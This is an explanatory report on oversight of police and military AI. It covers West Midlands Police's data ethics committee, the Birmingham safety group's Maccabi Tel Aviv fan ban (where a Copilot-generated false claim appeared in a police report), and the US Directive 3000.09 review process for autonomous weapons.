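A second check on a face match happens only after a police force has decided to use the software. West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, asks an outside committee for advice on such decisions. The committee can't block a tool from being used, but most of its papers are public, so the public can follow a tool from the first proposal to rejection or use.

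### Members and procedure

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build statistical models from police records. A year later the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who holds the chief constable to account, created the committee to advise on the Lab's work. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) describes it as the first of its kind in UK policing. Marion Oswald, a legal academic at Northumbria University, chaired the committee from the start and still held the post in 2024.

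Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), members should include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and people from campaign and crime-prevention groups. The force and the commissioner's office each have a senior representative. Members are unpaid and usually serve three years. The commissioner and the chief constable receive the committee's advice. The commissioner also appoints most of its members with the chief constable's agreement, and the two can jointly remove a member if they consider it in the public interest.

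A proposal reaches the committee once the Lab has explored the data and the force's executive team has approved the idea. At a private meeting, usually held every three months, Lab staff present the project, answer questions and leave. The members then look for a consensus, and any member who disagrees can have their disagreement recorded. The committee can advise the force to approve the project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, once a tool is in use, advise the force to continue or change course.

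The chief constable and the commissioner must consider the committee's advice but need not follow it. The commissioner must also consent to any project that is not purely operational. If either departs from the advice, the committee should be told and will ordinarily receive reasons. In very exceptional cases, such as those involving national security, the chief constable can withhold a project from the committee but must explain this to the commissioner. The 2019 terms covered only the Lab's projects. Briefing papers, minutes and advice are normally public, although the chief constable and the commissioner decide what to withhold.

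Between April 2019 and September 2020 the committee reviewed 18 projects. The Lab submitted 13, the Home Office submitted a facial recognition pilot, and four came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project to build analytical tools for several forces. Some of the models predicted who might commit a crime or where. Others were designed to find patterns, such as which factors affect the outcome of rape investigations.

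Most of the research on the committee comes from people who belong to it. Oswald, the committee's chair, based her 2022 paper on 18 months of published minutes and her own experience, and she acknowledges that critics could consider her too close to the process. A larger study by Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, drew on the committee's papers, an examination of two of the Lab's tools, and interviews with 26 people: ten committee members, six people who worked for the Lab or the police, and ten representatives of community groups. Two of the eight researchers sat on the committee, so colleagues without a direct link to it selected the committee and Lab interviewees and analysed what they said.

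### The most serious violence model

In November 2019 the National Data Analytics Solution brought the committee a model called Most Serious Violence. It scored people on how likely they were to commit a violent crime with a gun or knife within two years, using data from the West Midlands and West Yorkshire forces, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2019). The project's paper, *Briefing Note NDAS MSV* (2019), described the model as nearly ready for operational use. The committee therefore saw it after the developers had made most of their choices.

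Futurism, citing documents obtained by Wired, reported that a March 2020 briefing disclosed a coding error in the definition of the training data. The error had made the model unviable as designed. A committee member urged the team to work out why the model had failed, since knowing what doesn't work is also valuable (*EC Responses and Advice*, 2020).

The team submitted new results in July. Oswald reports that the model's precision was 38% at best, meaning that at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would not do what it predicted. The committee advised against proceeding with the project, mainly because of these results and too few safeguards on what the police might do to people with high scores.

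A precision of 38% would be respectable in breast screening, where most recalled women turn out to be healthy. But those women only have more tests, while someone wrongly flagged as a future attacker might be visited by police. The number of false alarms a force can accept depends on how officers respond to each one, so the committee repeatedly asked about those responses as well as the statistics.

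The project team withdrew the model, and no police force ever used it. Interviewees in the 2024 study described this as one of the committee's successes. One, from either the Lab or the police, recalled members repeatedly objecting that a precision of 54% was too low, before anyone knew that the true figure was much lower. The interviewee said the team shelved the project partly because of these objections.

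The committee's role is harder to judge because the coding error was known in March, four months before the committee advised against the model. The team might have abandoned a model with such poor results anyway. The committee questioned the model's accuracy and how police would use it, but there's no evidence that it found the error. The committee was an adviser, and it didn't have to make the final decision because it and the project team ended up agreeing.

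### The offender management model

The Lab's offender management model forecasts whether a known offender will move on to high-harm crime in the next two years, and a companion tool scores the harm each offender has already done. Staff who supervise offenders see both results on a dashboard. The Lab first brought the model to the committee in 2019 and was still testing it in 2024.

Early questions from members led the Lab to test and change the model's data. Members asked whether any of the model's inputs could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly. A Lab employee told Oswald and colleagues that the team then tested this statistically and found that none could. The Lab also removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing. Such records show whom officers chose to search, so they can bias a model even if every entry is accurate. Another interviewee said that removing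 data in response to the committee's concerns did not make the model less accurate.

A member recalled that the committee had persuaded the Lab to leave people whom police had suspected but never charged out of the model, but the published papers suggest that the original model never included them. Interviews alone are therefore an uncertain guide to what the committee changed.

An internal evaluation in 2022 put the model's accuracy at 92%, sensitivity at 75%, specificity at 93% and precision at 38%. The table shows roughly what these rates imply for 1,000 offenders.

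| | Moved to high-harm crime | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the person | 41 | 66 |
| Model did not flag the person | 13 | 880 |

Most of the people the model flagged did not move to high-harm crime, even though it correctly classified 93% of all those who did not. Its 92% accuracy is no reason for confidence, because a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 95% of the time. The Lab cautioned that performance was hard to assess because few people had moved to high-harm crime during the evaluation period. An initial rebuild in 2022 improved the precision considerably.

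In 2019 the committee had praised the Lab for trying to avoid wrongly flagging people. The minutes record no comment on the evaluation's finding that precision had fallen. Members may have discussed it, since the minutes aren't a full transcript. But a busy volunteer could easily see the 92% and 93% figures and miss the significance of the 38%.

The evaluation also recommended adding data on suspects who had not been charged. The Lab argued that this would give a fuller picture and that offender managers already used such information. Committee members worried about the presumption of innocence and about a large rise in the number of people flagged as high risk. In June 2024 they asked for assurances about when someone might be flagged only because of this data, and the question was unresolved when Oswald and colleagues finished their study. The chief constable could settle the matter against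 the committee's advice.

### Second-hand information and missing follow-up

Oswald writes that committee members rely on the force and the Lab to explain how a model relates to a policing problem and how it may affect people. Members can't demand documents, start an investigation or audit whether anyone followed their advice. They therefore depend on the force as their only source of information, although the offender management model had an outside evaluation in 2022 as well as the Lab's own.

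Operational knowledge is particularly hard to get. The Lab's data scientists build the tools but don't decide how officers use them. When the committee discussed a model that predicted where knife crime would occur, for example, members asked whether the force would use the predictions to justify searching people without suspicion. An officer can answer that better than a statistician. West Midlands Police (2022) said in a freedom of information reply that it began testing a knife crime model in November 2021.

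The committee's terms reserve a seat for a senior officer. An assistant chief constable attended in May 2023, but in March 2024 the chair asked whether a senior officer would attend future meetings (*Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice*, 2024). Officers also change jobs often, and one committee member complained that they tend to leave just as they have learned what they are doing, so the committee has to keep rebuilding the relationship.

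Interviewees described weak follow-up more consistently than any other problem. The 2019 terms allowed the committee to review how a tool had performed in use, but an interviewee from the Lab or police knew of no specific requirement to bring a project back after review. The committee tracked its recommendations in a spreadsheet that one member called imperfect. The same member thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that some apparently stalled projects were going ahead without the committee's knowledge. Oswald and colleagues found no public document recording whether the force had followed the committee's advice on each project.

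To protect the committee's independence, Lab staff leave before the members deliberate. The staff then have to learn the reasons for a recommendation from the minutes, and have occasionally addressed the wrong concern as a result. Oswald and colleagues suggest inviting them back at the end of the meeting to hear the advice and the reasons for it, which would still let members deliberate alone.

The committee's early members struggled with the statistics, so it recruited more people who understood them. One member without that background said there was no longer any need to understand some of the technical material. This division of labour is sensible, and training everyone would take too long. But two or three people may then be the only ones able to notice a fall in precision, and the committee could miss it if they are absent from a meeting or assume that another specialist has checked.

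### Would a veto be better?

Supporters of the committee can point to the changes to the offender management model and to the committee's effect on proposals it never sees. Lab staff said they now warn colleagues that a poorly prepared idea would not stand up to the committee's questions. One officer could think of no recommendation that they had simply ignored. The committee's advice can also carry over to later projects. In 2023 the Lab promised that, in planning a broader analysis, it would take account of major amendments the committee had sought to a 2020 study of youth violence (West Midlands Police's *DAL Briefing Note Serious Violence Precursors*, 2023).

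There is much less evidence that the committee increases public trust. The community representatives whom Oswald and colleagues interviewed generally hadn't heard of it, and one doubted that the researchers would find anyone who had read the minutes. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's office said it had advertised vacancies through a specialist agency to reach ethnic minorities and other groups, but a committee member said that recruiting a more diverse committee had been difficult. Publishing the committee's papers allows researchers and journalists to examine the force's plans, but it can't reassure residents who don't know the papers exist.

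The main objection to an advisory committee is that it gives credibility to tools it can't control. Oswald accepts that the committee gives some validation to projects that go ahead, and that it has no legal powers, no budget of its own and no secure future. One police interviewee described having to rewrite or refuse the committee's conclusions because the language was inaccurate. The corrections may have been justified, but they show how much control the force can have over criticism of its own projects.

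Yet the same interviewee complained that some finished tools were sitting unused because colleagues were waiting for the committee's permission. The committee's advice can therefore work almost like a veto if staff treat it as one. This encourages caution but weakens accountability, because nobody has formally decided to stop the tool. This effect also depends on habits that a new chief constable could quickly change.

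A real veto would have made no difference to the most serious violence model. It might matter a great deal in the dispute over suspect data, where the committee has doubts and the force wants to proceed. But a veto would give unelected volunteers control over decisions for which the chief constable is responsible. Police interviewees already objected when members questioned whether the force should use drones at all, saying the chief constable had made that decision. Members replied that they can't judge the ethics of a tool without asking what it is for.

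A veto also wouldn't help with tools the committee never sees, and it might make the force less willing to bring the committee unfinished ideas. Better information and follow-up therefore seem more urgent than binding powers. Oswald and colleagues recommend recording each piece of advice and its effect on the project, and making the record public where possible. If the force also had to publish its reasons for rejecting advice, the commissioner and the public could challenge them. The record would also help settle the argument about the committee's influence by showing how often the force acts against advice and on which questions. In a 2023 response to the government's plans for AI regulation, Oswald asked that review bodies have proper resources, a place in the process of developing or buying technology, and support from senior leaders.

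### The panel since 2024

In 2024, a court ruled that the transfer of the commissioner's powers to the regional mayor was unlawful, which removed one threat to the committee's position. The re-elected commissioner, Simon Foster, wanted to make the committee a core function of his office (*Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice*, June 2024). It has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, with updated terms of reference.

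The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives a clear recent example of the panel changing a tool. The force wanted an AI chatbot to answer calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. Panel members worried that callers might think they were talking to a person, and that the chatbot would fail people who had trouble with the language or needed emergency help. The force now tells callers that they are talking to a machine and lets them bypass it to reach a human. Anyone can check these safeguards by calling the number.

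The panel also reviewed an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases, as victims or perpetrators, will later commit or suffer high-harm crime. Members feared large numbers of false positives and false negatives, and asked the Lab to develop the algorithm further and bring it back. They also considered software that searches video evidence for objects, and suggested limiting its use to serious crimes.

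The annual report describes advice that the force accepted but none that it rejected. It mentions the 2024 study's praise but not its criticism of follow-up. It also doesn't give a figure for how much of the committee's advice was secret, although the original terms called for one every year.

The 2024/25 report also does not record any referral of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. According to the AI Incident Database, Copilot reportedly produced an error in the force's case for banning visiting supporters from a football match in November 2025.

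The West Midlands model has influenced other forces, but copying is harder to show. One committee member planned to use the experience to develop an ethics committee elsewhere, according to Oswald and colleagues. Neighbouring West Mercia had a Data Ethics Forum by October 2025, but its origins are unclear (University of Northampton, *West Mercia Police (Office for Police and Crime Commissioner)*). West Yorkshire's ethics committee can't be a copy, because it dates from 2016 (West Yorkshire Combined Authority, *Joint Independent Ethics Committee*).

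Oswald proposed a national version of the committee in 2022, with clear rules on which projects it would review and a way to audit what happened to its advice. By September 2025 the Home Office had a police ethics advisory group. Its terms of reference, published as *Police ethics advisory group*, place it within the remit of the department's science and technology ethics committee. The group advises the Home Office on the tools it provides to police, but it doesn't establish a local committee for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales.

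## The Birmingham safety group and the football match that never took place

West Midlands Police has an ethics committee that advises it on data tools. In the autumn of 2025, the force was advising a safety group in Birmingham that had to assess a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due to be played on 6 November. The group advised that no away fans should attend. Eight days after giving that advice, it considered a police report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, but no such match had taken place. Someone at the force later told inspectors that the claim came from the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot.

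The group was acting as a case panel, but its members almost certainly did not know they were seeing AI output. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the chief constable did not know about it at first. People in experiments on AI advice usually know which answer came from the machine and can decide how far to trust it, whereas the Birmingham members could only decide how far to trust the police.

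### What a safety advisory group does

A safety advisory group is a local forum where a council, the police, event organisers and other bodies discuss how to keep people safe at an event. Councils issue safety certificates under the Safety of Sports Grounds Act 1975, and these groups advise on the certificates' conditions. According to the BBC, Birmingham's group includes several parts of the city council, such as licensing and highways. Councillors also sat on it for this match, which is uncommon elsewhere.

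The group doesn't hold a special meeting for every match. The Sports Grounds Safety Authority, the government's adviser on stadium safety, first suggested one for this match, and Aston Villa and the police supported the idea.

Formally, the group only advises. According to Westminster Brief, Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that the council made the decision on the group's advice, and that the group acted on a police recommendation. But Birmingham City Council's *Statement on Safety Advisory Group's decision on Aston Villa FC* (2025) attributed the decision to the group and its basis to the police. Simon Foster, the police and crime commissioner, told MPs that the group was accountable and that the police had not made the decision. Mahmood said she could not override the police's risk assessment. Each account was partly true, but together they left nobody clearly answerable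 for the ban.

### From the first briefing to the match

The most detailed account of the police's part in the decision is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January 2026. Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, drew on 20 interviews and about 200 documents. He said his views were preliminary and might change as new information arrived.

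At first the police planned to accommodate the visiting fans, even though in early September they had received intelligence of a call among some local communities to "arm themselves". They changed their position after an online meeting with Dutch police on 1 October and a review of official Dutch reports. There had been significant disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting. The West Midlands officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes, so inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

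The group first met on 7 October. The next day the police gold commander, who was in overall charge of the operation, recommended in writing that the group review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair replied on 9 October that there had been "challenge" to the police's preference for no away fans, and asked for a clearer rationale. The commander answered on 10 October.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What inspectors or MPs later found |
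|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police briefed the group orally | Mostly accurate about Amsterdam, but misleading about contact with local Jewish groups |
| 10 October | Police wrote to the chair | Inaccurate and unbalanced about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Police gave a second oral briefing; the group advised admitting no away fans | The briefing did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | The group considered a written police report and made a fresh assessment | The report contained several errors, including the West Ham match |
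| 3 November | The group met for a fourth time | No specific finding |
| 6 November | Aston Villa played Maccabi without away fans | Policing cost an estimated £2 million |

The advice of 16 October caused an outcry, and the prime minister publicly called it wrong. The group's chair then asked the police for a written report setting out the information behind their risk assessment. The group would use the report to reconsider the whole question, so the chair wanted it to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

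### What Copilot could have influenced

The Copilot error, a West Ham match that never took place, appeared in the report for the 24 October meeting, so it can't have influenced the advice the group gave on 16 October. Press accounts still often link the ban to the error, as in The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report for the 24 October meeting and traces only the West Ham match to AI.

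The error was still relevant, however. In Birmingham City Council's letter to the MPs, *Safety Advisory Group meetings regarding Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2025), a senior official insisted that on 24 October the group had reached "an entirely new assessment" rather than confirming the first. The group kept the ban, so it had decided a second time to exclude away fans with the invented match in its papers. By then the decision mattered much less in practice because, according to Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, Maccabi had announced on 20 October that it would refuse any tickets.

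Other AI output may have reached the group's chair before the original advice. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that some information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The letter mentioned people being thrown into a river, and described the violence as organised and aimed at Muslims. The MPs relied partly on confidential evidence and did not specify which statements came from AI. They also described the false claims about fans' behaviour in the later report as partly AI-generated, a stronger claim than Cooke made in January.

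It's hard to tell how much difference the AI material in the letter made. The police already preferred to exclude away fans when the chair asked for their reasons on 9 October, and neither inquiry reported whether the chair showed the reply to the other members. Cooke found the officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but he thought those errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. AI may therefore have strengthened the police's existing view, but the published evidence doesn't show that it created that view.

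There is also no published finding that a member questioned the West Ham match at the meeting on 24 October. The MPs had recordings of all four meetings and criticised the group for challenging the police too little, but they did not say whether anyone asked about this match. Senior officers repeated some of Copilot's inaccurate information at the 24 October meeting.

### What one careful reviewer could have caught

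The table below gives Cooke's eight examples and suggests where a reviewer could have checked each one.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found | Where a reviewer could have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | A fixture list |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200 | The force's own record of the Dutch briefing, which said about 2,000 |
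| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | The original sources |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas | The Dutch police |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | There were three recorded incidents involving flags | Official Dutch reports |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver | Official Dutch reports |
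| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Official Dutch reports |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | Official Dutch reports |

A reviewer with only a fixture list would have caught one of the eight errors. The official Dutch reports, which the police had reviewed when planning for the match, would have exposed four more. Comparing the report with the force's notes would have cast doubt on the figure of 5,000 officers. The last two errors would have been harder to check, but a call to Amsterdam would probably have settled at least one of them.

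Finding that a match never took place would also have been a strong sign that nobody had verified the report, and a good reason to check everything else in it. Someone without a fixture list might have discovered the error by asking the obvious question of how police in London had managed Maccabi's supposed visit two years earlier.

Even the police's own documents should have prompted questions. In their 10 October letter, the police wrote that 2,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but in their report two weeks later they put the number at 5,000. The larger figure supposedly covered several days, so the two might have been compatible, but a reader could have asked for an explanation. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with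 an Israeli national team match in Paris.

An accurate report might still have led the group to exclude away fans. The intelligence about local threats was genuine, and a terrorist had attacked a Manchester synagogue on 2 October. The Dutch police also confirmed telling the force that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they blamed the behaviour of both fans and locals. A reviewer could have made sure that the group was weighing real risks, but couldn't have shown which option was right. The match didn't settle the question either, because nobody knows what would have happened if the fans had come.

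### Why many members did not add up to many checks

In principle, a group should be good at catching a false claim, because only one member has to check it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of a group's 12 members independently has a 10% chance of checking whether the West Ham match took place. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If trust in the police lowers each member's chance to 2%, the group's chance falls to 22%. One person with a clear duty to check every claim would probably do better.

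The Birmingham members had several reasons to leave the checking to the police. The group relied on the police as its single source on Amsterdam. A highways official knows about road closures and a licensing officer about alcohol sales, but neither would normally know what Israeli fans had done in another country a year earlier. The group could have partly avoided this dependence because, as the Home Affairs Committee pointed out, the events were on the public record. The MPs accepted that the group would not want to second-guess its partners, but thought it should have looked at the evidence more critically.

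Cooke noted the unusually high number of police officers at the meetings, and their seniority. A junior council official who doubted the account of Amsterdam would have had to contradict several senior officers on a policing question. The extra officers did not give the meetings another source of information.

The police also presented their preferred option very firmly. Cooke concluded that this left members "little or no option" but to accept that a ban was the only way to protect the public. The police had considered alternatives earlier, and forces sometimes keep visiting fans in a "bubble", separate from home fans and the local community. A paper that set out the risks and costs of each option would have let members compare them. With a single recommendation, members were mostly left to agree or to explain why they would take responsibility for ignoring a warning.

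The group pushed back once, on 9 October, when the chair asked for a clearer rationale. But the chair was asking the people who had made the recommendation to justify it, and they responded with a stronger case containing false statements. After the public outcry, the chair asked for a written report and received a longer document with more errors. The MPs concluded that the group had given the police an opportunity to "harden their evidence". The group might have learned more by asking for evidence against the recommendation, or by asking another body to assess the same facts.

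Cooke attributes the police's errors mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence that supports a view one already holds. The force spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. Those forces might also have reported trouble, but they might have described how they kept visiting fans under control.

The errors also suggest confirmation bias. Apart from the West Ham match, all the inaccuracies in the table made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous. If seven unrelated mistakes were each as likely to understate the danger as to exaggerate it, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would be 1 in 128. This is only a rough guide, because the mistakes were related and Cooke did not claim to list every one. Still, careless note-taking alone would be unlikely to explain the pattern.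 Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment.

The force's own checks were also weaker than the members could have known. Some of the material in the 24 October report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence, who was best placed to question the report, took no part in preparing it. The silver commander, who led the detailed planning, wrote the report and the most senior level of the force approved it, so to the group it would have looked like the product of several checks.

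Some councillors had their own views on the match, but these gave little protection against a one-sided briefing. One had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel it. At the 7 October meeting, she did not declare this interest and called some Maccabi fans "thugs". She withdrew from the 24 October meeting on the group's advice. Another councillor declared that he had campaigned against the match and told the group that his community didn't want it to go ahead. The MPs couldn't establish whether politics had affected the advice, but they concluded that councillors with a stated political aim had too much opportunity to influence it.

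### What only a group could have supplied

A reviewer could not have learned from a fixture list how Birmingham's Jewish residents felt about the ban. The police consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish organisation, but its representative warned them that he did not speak for the local community. He also said that a ban "would not go down well" and would feel like an attack on Jewish people, whether or not they supported Maccabi. The police consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban.

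On 7 October, however, the police told the group that probably every community in Birmingham had raised concerns about the match, including Jewish community groups. A member with close ties to local synagogues could have questioned this immediately. Other members had no obvious reason to doubt it, and the claim may have reassured them that the police had already heard the likely objections.

Timing made this worse. The police said they had limited contact with the local community out of respect for the Jewish High Holy Days, but Cooke rejected this explanation. Aston Villa then asked the group to bring its meeting forward to 16 October, before the delayed community meetings took place. A chair can prevent this by refusing to put a recommendation to the group until members have heard from the people it affects most.

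With a Jewish representative, the group would have heard a serious argument against the ban before it gave its advice, and would not have had to rely on the police to describe that argument. One person might still have struggled to change the outcome against so many senior officers, and no single member can speak for a whole community.

Other organisations could have given the group more options. Birmingham City Council asked the Sports Grounds Safety Authority whether central government could help, but the authority's sponsoring department said it had no way to do so. Cooke thought the force might have explored more ways to manage visiting fans if it had been certain of extra funding. The Home Office, which is responsible for football policing, learned on 8 October that a ban was likely, but the government took no effective action until after the group announced its advice. An individual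 reviewer might have seen that more money was needed but couldn't have provided it.

Ministers and the police were also weighing different harms. The police concentrated on immediate disorder and relations with local communities, while ministers cared about what it would mean for a British city to exclude an Israeli club's supporters. The MPs concluded that safety advisory groups are not equipped to balance local and national concerns, and recommended that the government consider a way to escalate rare cases like this one. Escalation would also make ministers answerable for the political part of the decision.

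Sharing information with more people increases the risk of leaks. The 24 October report contained sensitive intelligence that the police should have removed, and someone leaked it to the media. Even before that, some members believed that someone had leaked the group's impending decision. After an experience like this, a police force may be tempted to tell the next group less, which would make its members more dependent on the summary they receive. A better solution might be to let one or two vetted members examine the full evidence and tell the group how reliable it is.

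### The chief constable's correction

Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations for the West Ham error. On 1 December 2025 he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He also told the inspectorate that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report, although another interviewee described the error to inspectors as "an AI hallucination".

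On 12 January Guildford wrote to the MPs to confirm that the claim had come from Copilot. He apologised, and said he had honestly believed his earlier answers because of advice he had received. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it. But the MPs understood that people in the force had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January, and thought he should have looked into it after their questions in December.

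Mahmood said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, as reported in The Independent's *Home Secretary says she has no confidence in police boss*. She had no power to dismiss him herself, but he had retired by the time the MPs published their report on 22 February.

### Investigations and new rules

On 26 August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said it was investigating five people. It had found an indication of possible gross misconduct by three of them: Guildford, a staff member and a senior officer who helped compile the 24 October report. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The other two, both senior officers, are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not yet reached a conclusion about anyone's conduct, and it stressed that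 disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

The inspectorate published its final report in September, after Cooke had left. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), inspectors found that safety advisory groups vary greatly and that some councils don't run them. They also found that guidance and training did not adequately prepare police commanders to work with these groups. Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* reports 37 recommendations, including a review led by ministers within a year and a national risk matrix with a threshold for escalating events to a regional or national level.

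In May, Crabb (2026) said in *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* that new guidance for the groups would cover changes to the role of chairs, a process for escalating difficult cases, training for chairs and declarations of political interests. He gave September 2026 as the publication date, but the inspectorate, in its report that month, asked the UK Resilience Academy to publish revised guidance by the end of the year. The MPs had recommended keeping elected politicians off the groups, so requiring them to declare their interests would be a milder change. In its reply, summarised in the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government committed to exploring stronger guidance and possible criteria for designating matches of national significance.

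Birmingham's own reforms are less clear. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (February 2026), the council leader said an independent review of the group would report shortly. The council had already agreed the review should cover councillors' declarations of interest.

West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional. The ban may have a limited effect, because the MPs' evidence suggests that the Copilot search was already unauthorised. The inspectorate has recommended that chief constables apply strong quality checks to any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI. It also wants the revised guidance to tell event organisers and safety group members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify anything the AI produces.

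A declaration would have warned the Birmingham members to be careful, but only if the person who ran the search had told the report's author and the author had told the group. Checks that apply only to AI material could also miss most of the problem. On Cooke's preliminary account, they would have covered one of his eight examples. Even if AI produced several more, the figure of 5,000 officers appears to have come from a human misunderstanding or assumption. A reviewer who asked for a source for every important claim would not need to know which claims AI had written.

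## Review boards for military and national security AI

Members of the Birmingham safety group could have checked many of the police's claims against public sources. People who review military AI often work from classified evidence, so outsiders can rarely check either the evidence or the reviewers. The United States has nonetheless published detailed rules for one governance committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials who decide whether the armed forces may build and use an autonomous weapon. The public knows far less about the intelligence staff, lawyers and planners who work more like a case panel, examining a proposed target before a commander decides whether to attack it.

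### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if its operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

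The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three officials decide whether a weapon meets this standard before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

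| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The weapon, training and procedures have been shown to allow for it |
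| Reliability | The design limits failures, and test plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and staff can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Later problems | No separate requirement | Staff have a way to monitor changes that could cause failures |

All three officials must approve, so each has a veto. The committee's decisions are binding, unlike those of the West Midlands police panel. The second review matters because the first relies largely on designs and plans. However, two of the three officials take part in both reviews, so they may be judging a weapon they have already supported.

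A working group with members from ten offices helps senior leaders. It includes lawyers, testers and the Pentagon's AI office, but every member must be a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group gathers the information these leaders need and puts "the paper package together".

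The three officials could therefore come to depend on a single source of information. They have some protection, because their own offices send people to the working group and the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates the weapons it oversees. But the military service that wants the weapon must also test it. Requiring all three to sign off adds little if they rely on the same test report and nobody questions how the service chose the test conditions.

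An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review, as with updates to hospital software.

### Exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. This exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may have only seconds to respond. Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. Laboratory work and field experiments can go ahead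 before the first review, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to police because it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Suppose a drone can find and attack tanks by itself, but its crew has orders to select each tank. The drone could avoid senior review even though the only barrier to autonomous use is an order. Commanders are not allowed to use it autonomously without approval, but a crew that has lost its radio link in battle would have a strong reason to do so.

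The service developing a weapon first judges whether it needs senior review, and the working group advises the service if asked. Pentagon guidance is supposed to require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, which would at least let an auditor look for doubtful decisions.

Software that only recommends targets may also escape the review, because the directive covers only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software and people leading to an attack should count as a weapon system itself. At present, a program that proposes hundreds of targets to human staff may face neither of the two senior reviews that may apply to a drone that chooses one tank.

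The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials involved in its two stages. The waiver clause sets no time limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls such provisions significant loopholes. Legislators have drafted a rule that would require the secretary of defense to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to a summary by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. The notice could have a classified annex, so the public might still learn little.

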